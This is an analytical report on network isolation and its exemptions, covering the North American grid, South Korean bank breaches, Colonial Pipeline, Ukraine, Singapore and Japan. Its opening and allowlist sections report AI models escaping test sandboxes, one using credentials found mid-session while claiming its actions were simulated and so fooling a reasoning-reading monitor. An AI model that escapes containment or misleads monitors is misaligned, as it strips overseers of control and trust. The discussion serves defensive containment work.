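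Tracing cables works only if the inspector continues past the first expected destination. At Davis-Besse, a cable from the plant's network led to the company's office network, which was probably on the diagram. The dangerous line joined the office network at another point, so an inspector who stopped on reaching the office network would have missed it.

Tracing cables reveals little about a sandbox's isolation, because software decides where its traffic can go and the same cable may carry both permitted and forbidden requests. The equivalent check is to try to get out of the sandbox before each run. Anthropic acknowledged in July that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. It now asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

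A live test is a better check than reading the settings, because the reader may share a mistaken assumption with whoever wrote them. A program inside the sandbox could try to contact a server that the testers control. If the server receives anything, the run doesn't start. The testers should also try the program in a sandbox they have deliberately opened, because the server would receive nothing whether the sandbox was sealed or the test was broken.

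The result of an isolation test also depends on where the test starts and which credentials it uses. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the container (a kind of sandbox) that held the exercise had direct internet access, so a single attempt to connect from inside would have revealed the problem. Mythos 5, by contrast, reached the internet with credentials it found about 30 steps into a session of almost 1,900. A test from the model's first machine, without those credentials, might have passed. Testers would need to try every machine in the exercise, using every password and key the model could find there.

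Even a thorough test only shows the state of the sandbox when it was tested, so someone also has to monitor the traffic during the run. Isolation makes this easier because they don't have to judge whether each request is legitimate, as they would on a connected network. If the sandbox is only allowed to connect to the model, traffic to any other outside address means the isolation has failed.

This kind of monitor also doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reads a model's reasoning and actions afterwards, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A record of network traffic would have shown connections to real addresses whatever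 the model wrote. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

The developer should run its own test even when a supplier has already run one. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their models the same false assurance about Irregular's environment, and a test by either company could have exposed the fault for everyone. According to OpenAI, Irregular has since added safeguards to the environment and is preparing a paper on containing such tests.

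Supporters of full isolation can reasonably say that much of this record doesn't count against them, because the systems weren't actually isolated. Davis-Besse had an unmonitored line around its firewall, South Korea's military had a server connected to both networks, and Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet. In each case, people claimed a separation that they had not checked. These failures support requiring proof of isolation, and a regulator could ask for recent test results instead of a network diagram.

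The defence doesn't cover the flash drive in 2008 or Stuxnet, since the affected networks would probably have passed a test for network links. An owner who wants to stop malware on removable media has to control the drives and laptops that people bring in, which depends more on daily discipline than on network design. An ordinary test of the isolation also wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI models whose escape prompted Anthropic's search, because they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

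## Do exemptions undo the rule?

Regulators who demand proof of isolation must also decide how to treat equipment that cannot meet their rules. A clock in a substation may have no way to lock out someone who keeps guessing its password, and replacing it could mean scrapping a device that otherwise works well. Regulators usually exempt such equipment. But if they grant exemptions freely and never review them, companies may follow the rule only where it is convenient.

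Whether exemptions undo the rule depends on who can grant them, what evidence they require, how long they last, what the company must do instead, and whether anyone counts them. The North American power grid has an unusually detailed public record on all of this because FERC, the federal regulator, made NERC report on exemptions every year. The grid's exemptions cover security requirements in general, and very few concern isolation itself.

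### How the grid excuses old equipment

FERC created these exemptions, called technical feasibility exceptions, in Order No. 706 in 2008. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, and many devices could not meet the first version of the grid's cybersecurity standards. FERC wanted to spare companies from having to retire such devices early or replace them at great cost.

Suppose a company has a panel that controls the doors of a substation, and the panel cannot lock out a user or raise an alert after repeated failed logins. The company's senior managers approve a request for an exception, and the company sends it to one of six regional bodies. The request explains why the panel cannot comply, what compensating measure the company will use, and how the company will eventually stop needing the exception. The compensating measure must provide comparable security. Once the regional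 body approves the request, auditors check the company against the compensating measure instead of the original requirement. If the company later installs an identical panel at another site, it needs a new approval.

NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) gives the grounds for the 329 exceptions in force on 30 June 2024. Regional bodies had approved 294 of them because compliance was not technically possible and 29 because it was operationally infeasible. They had approved only three because of excessive cost. The exceptions are more avoidable than they sound, since "not technically possible" usually means not possible on the device the company already owns. Most of the 44 exceptions that ended in the year to June 2024 did so because the company had replaced old equipment with equipment that could comply.

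### What the yearly numbers show

The number of exceptions fell substantially when a new version of the standards took effect in 2016. NERC's *2019 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2019) counted 426, and the total has declined since then.

| 30 June | Exceptions in force | Companies with exceptions | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 426 | 123 | 19,801 |
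| 2020 | 400 | 116 | 17,815 |
| 2021 | 376 | 114 | 11,299 |
| 2022 | – | 95 | 10,859 |
| 2023 | 329 | 95 | 10,500 |
| 2024 | 329 | 94 | 11,051 |

The decline had mostly stopped by 2023. In a September 2025 report that FERC quotes, NERC again described the number of companies as stable.

The end of a single exception accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in devices between 2020 and 2021, so progress was less broad than it appears. NERC's *2020 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2020) shows that two exceptions in the western region together covered 7,608 devices, or 43% of the total. NERC's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) records the end of one of these, which covered 4,318 devices. A regulator that counted only exceptions would have recorded this as a decrease of one.

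NERC has also miscounted exceptions. It first reported that 77 companies held exceptions in 2018, then corrected the figure to 120 because the first count had left out companies whose exceptions had not changed that year. In 2023 its database omitted the devices under any exception with a pending amendment, so the first count was 7,787 devices instead of 10,500. These mistakes happened even though a regional body had approved every exception and kept a file on it. A regulator that learned of exceptions only through occasional audits would know far less.

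The exceptions are concentrated in a few requirements. Of the 329 in force in June 2024, 140 were to the requirement to lock out a user or raise an alert after too many failed logins. NERC explains that simple, appliance-like devices often lack this feature, even when they are new. Another 68 covered devices that cannot force users to change their passwords, 52 covered keeping security logs, 30 covered verifying who is logging in, and 27 covered network ports that the company cannot close. Only three were to CIP-005, the perimeter standard, and one of those was to the rule that remote users must go through an intermediate system.

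So companies have seldom used exceptions to escape the isolation rules, but they do use isolation to justify exceptions to other rules. In one case that NERC describes, a company had devices that could not enforce password changes, so it relied on firewall rules and kept the devices isolated inside a perimeter. That is a sensible precaution for one device. But if a company excuses 200 devices from the password rules because the same perimeter protects them, an intruder who gets through will find 200 easy targets. A regional body that considers each request separately may not notice how many depend on the same firewall.

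### Exceptions without an end date

Order No. 706 called for a timeline for ending each exception, unless the company could justify not having one. But the great majority of exceptions in force in June 2024 had no planned expiry date, and at most four were due to expire over the following year.

Companies can also use exceptions to bring themselves back into compliance. The western region's total rose from 98 to 112 in the year to June 2024, mainly because one company obtained several exceptions while resolving an enforcement case. This may have been the right outcome if its devices could not comply. But a fall in violations could partly reflect a rise in exceptions, so a regulator needs to look at both.

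About a third of the grid companies with high- or medium-impact systems (94 of 270) held at least one exception to the rules. NERC's task force on exceptions reports that they have not harmed the grid's reliability and that the compensating measures provide security comparable to full compliance. This is weak evidence, because the task force consists of staff from NERC and the regional bodies that approve the exceptions, and it gave the same assessment in almost the same words in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The breakdown by requirement is more reassuring, because most exceptions let a company use a particular device that lacks a required feature, and the company must still meet the other requirements for that device.

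### Should companies be able to exempt themselves?

By 2019, NERC was arguing that the approval process took more effort than it was worth. Its task force thought ordinary audits could check compensating measures just as well. The task force suggested letting a company keep an exception without prior approval if it could later show auditors that the exception was reasonable and that it had taken appropriate compensating measures.

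NERC proposed something similar in the virtualisation standards it submitted to FERC in 2024. It would replace the old exceptions in nine requirements with the phrase "per system capability" and add the phrase to six requirements that had never allowed exceptions. The company with the door panel would document what the panel could not do, choose an equally effective measure itself, and show its evidence at the next audit.

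Power companies supported the change. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for utilities, told FERC that waiting for approval could delay security improvements, giving the example of a company adding a new door panel to an existing exception. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, complained that the process was long and had many steps. The companies also argued that some form of exception had to stay. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity in the Northwest, warned that replacing old equipment immediately could stop a system from working with other systems.

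The record of refusals gives their complaint some support. Regional bodies refused seven requests in the year to June 2024, one of them by accident. The most common reason was that the company had miscounted its devices. NERC (2023) lists similar reasons for the previous year, including a request that cited the wrong requirement. Approval seems to have worked mainly as a check on paperwork. But the number of refusals leaves out any weak requests that companies never made because they knew someone would read them. Reviewers also looked at security at least some of the time. In 2019, one regional body turned down three requests because the company had not explained its controls and monitoring in enough detail.

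FERC agreed the process needed streamlining but thought NERC's version left too little oversight. Neither FERC nor NERC would know how many exceptions companies had taken, or why, except where an audit found them. NERC said a company would still have to take alternative measures, but this duty appeared only in its petition and comments, not in the standards that companies must follow.

NERC expected the number of exceptions to stay roughly stable. FERC was not convinced, partly because the new phrase would apply to six more requirements. The Edison Electric Institute had also said, contrary to NERC's forecast, that companies would increasingly need exceptions as the standards became more demanding. It gave the example of protective relays, which detect faults on the grid and disconnect the affected equipment.

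In Order No. 919, FERC accepted the phrase and did not require prior approval, but it ordered NERC to add three things:

- NERC must write clear criteria that tell companies when they may use an exception, what they must document, and that they must take alternative measures.
- Companies must report their exceptions to NERC or a regional body, stating the requirement, the reason and the alternative measure. NERC may ask for less detail about exceptions carried over from the old system.
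- NERC must give FERC an annual report with anonymised totals, a breakdown by requirement, and a discussion of the types of equipment and measures involved.

FERC let NERC choose where to put the criteria, but told it to have the programme ready for companies that adopt the new standards early. The first annual report is due 12 months after the standards become mandatory, which would be July 2029. After the first three reports, FERC may reconsider how often it needs them.

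This seems a reasonable compromise. The old approval process rarely rejected an exception on security grounds, while FERC could learn from the yearly count which requirements old equipment could not meet. The main drawback is that a company can now rely on an inadequate measure until someone reads its report or audits the company.

FERC's three additions also lack a plan for ending each exception, which is a less obvious drawback. Most companies gave no end date under the old system either, but they were supposed to justify the omission. MISO had suggested a central register of common exceptions, which would have made it easier to retire them once better equipment became available. FERC declined to require any particular commenter's plan, but NERC could still include the register, or a review date, in its programme.

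### An exception for an agent

When a sandbox blocks all network access by default, each entry on its allowlist is an exemption. Developers tend to judge an entry by what the service is for. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment through the single service permitted for installing software and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

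This exemption was modest by the grid's standards. It permitted only one service, for an ordinary purpose, so a reviewer would probably have approved it. But an exemption also lets in every weakness of the service it permits. Someone who allows a package service is thinking about packages, but the agent gets access to the whole program, including any flaws nobody has discovered yet.

A grid company that needs an exception to keep its old door panel knows at least one of the panel's weaknesses, because that weakness is why it needs the exception. The panel may have other, undiscovered flaws, but the company can choose a measure to match the one it knows about. If the panel cannot lock out a user who guesses passwords, a firewall rule can limit which computers may reach its login page. A developer who adds a package service to an allowlist knows of no such weakness, because the service appears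 to work properly. When choosing a compensating measure, the developer therefore has to assume that the service will fail in some unpredictable way and that the agent may spend hours looking for the flaw.

### Closing one allowlist entry

Suppose a developer adds the company's internal package service to a sandbox's allowlist so that an agent can build a reporting tool. By default, the entry has no end date or owner, and the security team may not know it exists. The developer can contain this exemption by giving it an expiry date and an owner, including it in a central count of exemptions, and adding a compensating measure.

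It is much easier to set an expiry date for an agent's exception than for a grid exception. A grid exception often has to last as long as the equipment it covers, possibly decades, while the agent may finish the reporting tool in an afternoon. The agent's exception could lapse when the task ends or after a week, whichever comes first. The complaint that South Korea's one-year relief for banks discourages investment hardly applies to an exception that a developer can renew in a minute. But a person should have to renew it, because an exception that renews itself has no real end date.

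The owner should be a named employee who records why the agent needs the service and decides whether to renew the entry. If the service's maker announces a security flaw, the owner must also find out whether it affects the sandbox. A contractor who will leave before the entry expires is a poor choice, since contractors' forgotten connections caused the failures at Davis-Besse and in South Korea's military network. The agent should not be able to add or renew entries itself.

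Exceptions are also easier to count for agents than for grid companies, which had to fill in forms, because the sandbox software can send each new entry to a central register automatically. The register should show how many sandboxes use the package service and what other systems the service can reach, because one entry can expose far more than another, just as one grid exception covered 4,318 devices. If researchers then find a flaw in the service, the security team can immediately cut off every sandbox that depends on it.

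These three features limit how long the entry stays open and help people respond when something goes wrong, but they do not stop an agent that finds a flaw on the first day, which is what the compensating measure is meant to do. The safest option is to copy the necessary packages into the sandbox before the agent starts and then delete the entry, much as the cloud version of Codex installs packages before it goes offline. If the agent has to choose packages as it works, the developer can run the package service on a separate machine that holds no passwords for other systems. A firewall outside that machine can restrict its connections to the registries it copies from and raise an alarm if it tries to reach anything else.

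The developer can judge any such measure by asking whether it would still work if the agent took complete control of the package service. The external firewall would still limit where the agent could go, but a setting inside the service that permits only approved packages would fail because the agent could change it.

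## Does isolation limit the damage of a break-in?

Isolation can be worth having even if it doesn't keep every intruder out. An intruder who takes over a bank's office computer but cannot get from there to the ledger may embarrass the bank but won't ruin it. Nobody seems to have run the ideal test of this claim, which would take many similar organisations, isolate half of them, and compare what each lost after an attacker got in somewhere. The best available evidence comes from a wave of attacks on South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 and two well-documented attacks on energy companies.

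### Five weeks of breaches in South Korea

On 30 September 2026, Shinhan Bank reported the theft of data on about 25,000 customers. According to The News International's *South Korea bank data breach* (2026), the intruder bypassed the login checks on a service for loan agents, who bring borrowers to the bank. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and the loan limits the bank had calculated, according to Lee Do-hoon's *Shinhan and KB Breached Through Work Systems, Not Customer Apps* (2026). Other banks soon found intruders in similar systems, which Lee listed a few days later.

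| Bank | System the attacker entered | Confirmed loss by early October |
|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Lookup service for loan agents | Data on about 25,000 customers |
| KB Kookmin | Mobile work system for staff | Data on 119 customers |
| Hana | Sales-support system | Data on 89 customers |
| BNK Busan | Web page for a mobile sales-support system | Data on outside developers |
| Woori | None confirmed | None |
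| NongHyup | None confirmed | None |

*Questions Left by October's Wave of Hacks* (Oh, 2026) reports a lawmaker's account that KB Kookmin Bank noticed the attacker on 27 September but took the visit for routine abnormal traffic and only blocked the internet address it came from. Two days later the attacker tried again from an address in Vietnam.

The attacks spread to savings banks, brokers, insurers and cryptocurrency firms. ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that Daishin Securities lost names, addresses and other details of 38,490 customers through a server linked to its online account-opening system. The FSC said on 5 November that firms had reported 40 incidents at 37 companies between the end of September and 3 November, with more than 473,000 records exposed. It does not appear to have published a later total.

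Two reports of that briefing disagree about what leaked. The Korea Herald's *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) says the data did not include customers' names, national identification numbers or account numbers. *473,000 Records Leaked From 37 Financial Firms* (Do, 2026) says that all three were common among the leaked records, and that the authorities had found no leaked account passwords. Do's version is more believable, since Shinhan and Daishin had already admitted losing names.

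The thieves also took about 1 billion won, or roughly $745,000. (Park's article gives $737 million, about a thousand times too much.) Most of the money came from pooled accounts that small firms manage themselves, such as reward-point accounts, deposit accounts at online lending platforms, and "hot wallets", which hold cryptocurrency on internet-connected computers. The authorities had not found any individual customer who had lost money.

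### How the attackers got in

The authorities have described the weak points only in general terms. According to Do, the incidents occurred mainly in areas such as login and access-control systems, programming interfaces for sales and management, and systems for development, testing or temporary use. The last group is awkward for the FSC, which said in 2022 that it would exempt development and test servers from the separation rule. Nobody has shown that attackers used an exempted server, but the FSC could check its own files to find out.

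Basic maintenance was also poor. *Sixteen Financial Firms Hacked* (Do, 2026) reports that 130 of 555 financial firms fell short in an official check. Common faults included missing security patches, unsupported software, and no round-the-clock monitoring. The results describe the industry as a whole and do not establish what went wrong at each breached firm. Lee Ki-hyuk, a professor at Chung-Ang University, thinks firms protected their core systems well but neglected those linked to partner companies because they did not see those systems as theirs to manage.

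At least one attacker had help from AI. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign that used ARTEX, an AI agent designed for security testing that looks for flaws, plans a route into a system and runs the commands. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) adds that the suspect, who may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, also used Claude Code. CrowdStrike concluded that one person with such tools can break into several organisations in a short time. The FSC said in mid-October that it was still investigating whether the same attacker was behind the various incidents.

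Containment matters more when attacks take little effort. When one person can try to break into every bank in a country, more banks will have an intruder somewhere in their networks, and their losses will depend more on how far the intruder can get.

### Did separation protect the core?

Separation may have worked in these breaches. The intruders got into web pages and staff tools, but there are no reports that they reached a bank's ledger or moved money out of customers' accounts. Park and Cho describe a view that separation at least protected the most important financial information.

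The other interpretation is that network separation was irrelevant to the leaks. Loan agents work outside the bank, so their service has to be reachable from outside, and a rule about internal networks does little to protect it. A senior official made a similar argument when he played down the link between the rule and the leaks.

Both readings can be partly right, since separation can protect the core network and still do nothing for data kept outside it. They differ on what the intruders would have done without the separation. Investigators could credit separation only if they had evidence that an intruder tried to get from a breached system into the core network and failed. A firewall that blocked such an attempt might have a record of it. The authorities have published no such evidence, and an attacker who wanted personal data may have taken what was on the first server and left.

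The possible loss also depends on how the loan-agent service got its data. If the bank copied a limited set of records onto the server every night, a thief could steal only that set. If the server instead sent each query to a database inside the bank, a thief who controlled the server could request one customer after another until they had everything the database would return. The possible loss would be very different even though the bank's network would be separated in both cases, apart from one approved connection. Shinhan has not said publicly which arrangement it used.

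The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) describes an earlier attack, in July 2025, when ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance for 64 hours. The separation rule covers insurers too, so this attack counts against the view that separation reliably protects the core.

The breaches support better checks on banks' outward-facing systems, but they are a poor argument for removing network separation, even if separation was irrelevant to them. At Shinhan, the attacker got past a login check. If the bank lifted its separation, similar checks would have to protect the ledger as well. Park Choon-sik, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, responded to the breaches by recommending stronger proof of identity and zero trust. Banks can add both to their outward-facing systems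 while keeping the core separate.

The stolen money is a small piece of evidence for isolation. South Korean law requires cryptocurrency exchanges to keep at least 80% of their customers' coins, by value, offline. An intruder who empties an exchange's hot wallets therefore cannot reach most of the coins over the internet, whether or not the exchange notices the theft in time. But this rule limits how much an exchange leaves within reach, and a bank could limit how many customer records are within reach without separating any more networks.

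### Why three banks cannot settle it

Shinhan, Hana and Woori were all in the first round of firms that the FSC allowed to connect their isolated systems to outside AI and security services. Shinhan and Hana later lost customer data, while Woori did not, but these outcomes are not evidence for or against relaxing the rule.

The relief opened a few connections to security services, and there is no public evidence that attackers used any of them. All three banks otherwise remained under the separation rule, so the comparison does not include a bank without separation. The size of each loss probably depended more on which system the attacker entered than on the relief. Shinhan's loan-agent service could expose far more people than Hana's sales tool did, with or without the relief.

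Woori also had advance warning, which had nothing to do with its network. As soon as it learned of the leaks at Shinhan and KB Kookmin, it checked the suspicious addresses and blocked them. A report in early October credited the security systems at Woori and NongHyup with stopping the attacks. If Woori had been the first target, it might have suffered a leak too.

### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping

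A break-in can also force an organisation to stop work, and a count of stolen records misses that damage. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast, supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. In spring 2021, criminals got into its office network with the password to a remote-access account. The account was no longer supposed to be in use, and it did not require a second proof of identity.

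Around 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer and told the control room, where a supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop. Just over an hour later, all 5,500 miles of pipeline had shut down. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate that the company wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the computers that ran the pipeline, if it had not already. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that the company also stopped the pipeline because the attack had hit the billing system and it was worried that it would not know how much to charge customers.

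Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's control systems, so the boundary appears to have held. But the pipeline didn't restart until 12 May, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the Justice Department later recovered.

Blount's explanation suggests that a barrier limits the damage only if its owner can trust it in an emergency. The supervisor had minutes to decide and could not quickly find out whether the malware had crossed. An outward-pointing diode would have made it much safer to keep pumping, but to solve the billing problem, Colonial would still have needed a way to store its meter readings and send the bills later.

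The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security in the United States, issued its first emergency directive within three weeks and a more detailed one that July. In 2022 it rewrote the second directive to specify results instead of particular measures. An operator must divide its networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if someone compromises the office systems, and the office systems can keep running safely if someone compromises the control systems. It must also list how the office and control systems depend on each other, along with every outside connection to the control systems. In November 2024 the TSA proposed permanent rules based on the directives.

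This is a better requirement than separation alone because it addresses both explanations for Colonial's shutdown. A company could show an inspector that its networks are separate and still be unable to deliver fuel without its billing software. Listing the dependencies should reveal that problem. A stricter test would be to disconnect the office network for a day and see whether fuel still flows.

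### The boundary in Ukraine

In Ukraine, attackers crossed the boundary and, on 23 December 2015, cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. The security training company SANS Institute and the North American grid's information-sharing centre reconstruct the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

The attackers had started at least six months earlier by emailing infected documents to office staff. From the office computers they collected passwords, including those that employees used to log in to the control network remotely. The companies had firewalls between the two networks, but the firewalls let remote users through. The remote connection apparently did not require a second proof of identity, so an attacker could log in with just an employee's stolen credentials.

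Once inside, the attackers spent months learning how each company's controls worked. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, in some cases while operators watched the cursor move across their screens. They also damaged the devices that relayed commands to the substations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

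The remote-access rules in CIP-005, the North American grid's perimeter standard, would have made the stolen passwords much less useful. SANS found that the companies had no monitoring inside the control network. Such monitoring might have caught the attackers during their months of preparation. An air gap between the office and the controls would have closed the route the attackers used, but engineers would have had to travel to the control centre to work.

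Power was back within about six hours because the Ukrainian companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand. Colonial's shutdown lasted five days, although the attackers seem never to have touched its controls. Two cases are too few to show that the boundary is unimportant. The Ukrainian companies had to run parts of their grid manually for months, and attackers with that much control could have tried to destroy equipment that takes far longer to replace. But manual operation reduced the damage in Ukraine after the boundary failed, and Colonial could have used a similar fallback even though its boundary held.

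### What the studies compare

No published study appears to compare losses from break-ins at organisations with and without legally required isolation. The closest studies are surveys by companies that sell security products, and they measure something slightly different.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2021), researchers interviewed staff at 537 organisations that had suffered a breach and estimated what each breach had cost. The average was $5.04 million for organisations that had not adopted zero trust and $3.28 million for those with a mature zero trust programme. The study is useful here because every organisation in it had already suffered a break-in. But organisations with zero trust may also have strict isolation, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Organisations that can afford a mature programme probably also have better backups, more staff and faster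 legal help, which could also lower the cost of a breach.

Akamai, which sells software for dividing networks into segments, surveyed 1,200 security and technology managers for *The State of Segmentation* (2023). Those who had segmented six critical areas of their business said they recovered from ransomware in four hours on average, about 11 hours faster than those who had segmented much less. This comparison is closer to a test of isolation, but the respondents reported their own recovery times, and a manager who has spent years on a segmentation project has a reason to remember it as a success.

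Even with better data, researchers would need a fairer way to compare organisations. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), show how simple statistics can make security look harmful by linking more spending or more software updates to more break-ins. A large bank, for example, attracts more attackers than a small one and also spends more on defence. When researchers account for each organisation's exposure and who is attacking it, better security is associated with fewer break-ins. A study of isolation would face the same problem, because laws tend to require isolation for the organisations that attackers most want to reach.

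### What regulators could publish

South Korea is in a good position to produce the missing evidence. It has a single regulator, hundreds of firms under one rule, and a plan to lift that rule in stages. But the FSC has so far broken down the autumn's incidents by type of firm, which says nothing about isolation. For each incident, it would also need to record:

- which system the intruder entered first, and whether that system was inside the separated network, outside it or under an exemption
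- whether the intruder tried to go further, and what stopped the attempt
- how long the intruder was inside before anyone noticed
- what the firm lost, including hours of interrupted service

The record should include firms like Woori and NongHyup, which faced attacks but lost nothing. If the FSC counted only firms with losses, it would leave out the cases where a defence worked best.

The plan to lift the rule first for the most capable firms will make the results hard to interpret. Those firms would probably suffer less than others under any rule, so the change might look safer than it is. The FSC could avoid this by setting a minimum standard and drawing lots among the firms that meet it to decide which go first. The second round of temporary relief already has far more eligible firms than places, so the FSC will have to turn most of them away anyway.

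Even if a lottery decided which firms kept the rule and which dropped it, comparing breaches alone would be unlikely to give a clear answer. About 6% of the 580 or so firms that the FSC oversees for this purpose reported an incident during the autumn wave. If lifting the rule doubled that share, a study would need about 330 firms with the rule and 330 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more firms than the industry has. Measuring how much damage follows a break-in would be harder still, because only the firms with a break-in would count.

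Deliberate tests would produce results much faster, because every firm tested would give a result, whether or not a criminal had attacked it. The FSC could have testers start from a server treated as already compromised, such as one used by loan agents, and record how far into the bank they get in a week. The FSC already plans to make large firms assess their weaknesses twice a year instead of once and include every outside contact point related to electronic transactions. It could add this test to those assessments and compare the firms that have kept separation with those that have relaxed it.

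The results would be valuable to attackers too. On 9 November, the Financial Security Institute detected a breach of its system for assessing financial firms. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) reports that the intruder may have obtained information that firms submitted about their security. A file showing how testers got from a web page to a bank's ledger would be much more useful to a thief than that information. The institute could keep such files on computers with no outside connection and publish only anonymised totals, as FERC will require NERC to do for exemptions on the American grid.

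## What does isolation cost in usefulness?

A regulator needs to know how much isolation hinders work as well as how much damage it prevents. A break-in costs the owner money only if it happens, but isolation gets in the way every working day. If a hospital doctor's computer loses its internet connection, a video consultation with a specialist elsewhere may become impossible, and looking up a rare drug takes longer because the doctor has to walk to another computer. The hospital's security software may miss updates and go out of date. If the doctor uses a personal phone instead, patient details may leave the hospital over a link that its security staff cannot see.

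The hospital gets less done when work is lost or slowed. Outdated defences and hidden workarounds are worse in one respect, because they weaken the security that the hospital disconnected its network to gain.

### Singapore's offline civil servants

In June 2016, Singapore announced that it would remove internet access from civil servants' work computers over the following year. The change would affect about 100,000 computers (The Star, *Singapore PM says sophisticated cyberattacks prompt internet shutdown on government computers*, 2016). Officials could request a second device for browsing, but that device could not open government email or citizens' data (GovInsider, *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government*). The government wanted to stop intruders from sending that data out. It also said that employees' work would remain the same (Liang, *Singapore to cut off internet access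 for government workers*, 2016).

Some employees disagreed. Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?* collected anonymous accounts about a year after the change. A tourism official's department had two internet terminals for 20 people, and the official walked over to one several times a day to download attachments. Another official, whose department dealt with national security, had to email spreadsheet formulas from an internet device to a work account, and often browsed on a personal phone because it was quicker than waiting for a shared laptop. A third, who handled highly sensitive material, thought the inconvenience was worth it.

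We can't estimate from a handful of interviews how much time the whole civil service lost, but small delays add up across so many people. If separation delayed each of 100,000 employees by ten minutes a day (an invented figure), the lost time would equal the work of about 2,000 full-time staff.

GovTech, the government's technology agency, later accepted the main complaint. Its *Secure Internet Surfing* says that the 2016 policy impeded productivity, and describes it as a last resort, adopted because no mature product could protect government data at the time. Singapore has since moved from separation to a controlled connection. Officials can now browse permitted websites on their work laptops through a service that loads each site in an isolated container elsewhere, and staff can request additions to the list of permitted sites. A second tool cleans downloaded files before they reach the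 laptop.

### Cutting off the hospitals

Singapore's public hospitals were still online in June 2018, when attackers stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics, and prescription records for 160,000 of them. CGTN's *Singapore disconnects healthcare computers from the Internet after cyberattack* quotes the deputy prime minister, Teo Chee Hean, as saying the government "could, and should" have separated the hospitals from the internet too, and that this would have disrupted the attack. By late July the government had disconnected staff computers across public healthcare.

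Patients soon felt the effects, which James Yip, the health ministry's chief data adviser, described to the official inquiry into the attack (*Internet separation has lengthened waiting times for patients*, The New Paper, 2018). Staff needed extra steps to book screening appointments and upload test results. To check a patient's insurance, they had to use a separate, shared device, so patients waited longer. Staff turned to their personal phones. Yip warned that using separate internet devices created new security risks, and he thought the arrangement was unsustainable.

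In January 2019, Singapore's health minister reported more serious problems to parliament in the *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (Ministry of Health, 2019). Separation had caused difficulties in emergency care and in the systems that help doctors choose prescriptions and treatments. Some hospitals without their own neurologists had used internet video to consult the National Neuroscience Institute about suspected strokes, where a quick diagnosis matters. Separation interfered with the video software, so the hospitals needed a dedicated leased line. The line brought the service back without restoring internet access, but someone had to notice the problem and pay for the fix.

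Under the minister's proposal, some administrative staff would have no internet access because their routine work did not need it. Most employees would browse on a separate device. Those who had to compare online information with a patient's records, such as a doctor looking up an obscure toxin, might get a "virtual browser". A guarded server opens the web page and sends the doctor's computer only a picture of it, so malicious code stays on the server. The ministry planned a six-month pilot with users such as pharmacists and emergency doctors.

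This evidence is stronger than the civil servants' complaints because it comes from the ministry that imposed the separation and had reason to play down the harm. But the ministry listed types of harm without measuring them, so nobody can compare the extra waiting with the theft that separation might have prevented.

### Three networks in Japanese town halls

Japan separated its municipal networks after attackers stole personal data from the national pension service in 2015. In December of that year, the internal affairs minister asked every local government to divide its systems into three parts, and they had finished by July 2017. One part handles data tied to residents' national identification numbers, including tax and welfare records. Another contains personnel, finance and other office systems, and connects to a closed network that links Japan's governments. The third connects to the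 internet. Prefectures also built shared internet gateways so that specialists could monitor the traffic of many towns at a few points.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Review of Local Government Information Security Measures* (2020), credits the programme with a large fall in security incidents and reports that malware infections dropped sharply after the shared gateways started operating. That is better evidence of a benefit than Singapore has produced. But the towns separated their networks and got the gateways at about the same time, so the gateways' monitoring could have contributed as much to the fall as the separation did.

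Towns complained that office work had become harder. The ministry's *Key Points of the Review* (2020) gives the examples of loading data into the identification-number systems and retrieving attachments from internet email. An official who received a spreadsheet from a local business could not open it directly in the finance system, because files had to go through a cleaning process before crossing between the two networks. Towns also wanted cloud software and remote work, which the original design had largely ruled out.

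The ministry responded by loosening the separation where it hindered office work most. It kept the identification-number systems apart, but let them receive data from two approved online services, one for local taxes and one for applications by residents. For the rest, towns could either keep an improved version of the old design, called the α model, or adopt a β model that moved office computers to the internet-connected part of the network. A third model, β′, also moved important systems such as finance and document management. *Strengthening Security through the Three-Layer Measures* (2023), published by Japan's Cabinet Office, describes the change as drawing on zero trust.

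To use the β model, a town had to control access to each kind of information separately, monitor its systems, train its staff and have a team ready to respond to an attack. At the time of the review, only 65% of municipalities had a response team, and about half had not clearly defined what such a team should do. Four years later, some towns still wanted to move to β′ but did not know how, so the ministry published a step-by-step guide, *Procedures for Moving to the β′ Model* (2024).

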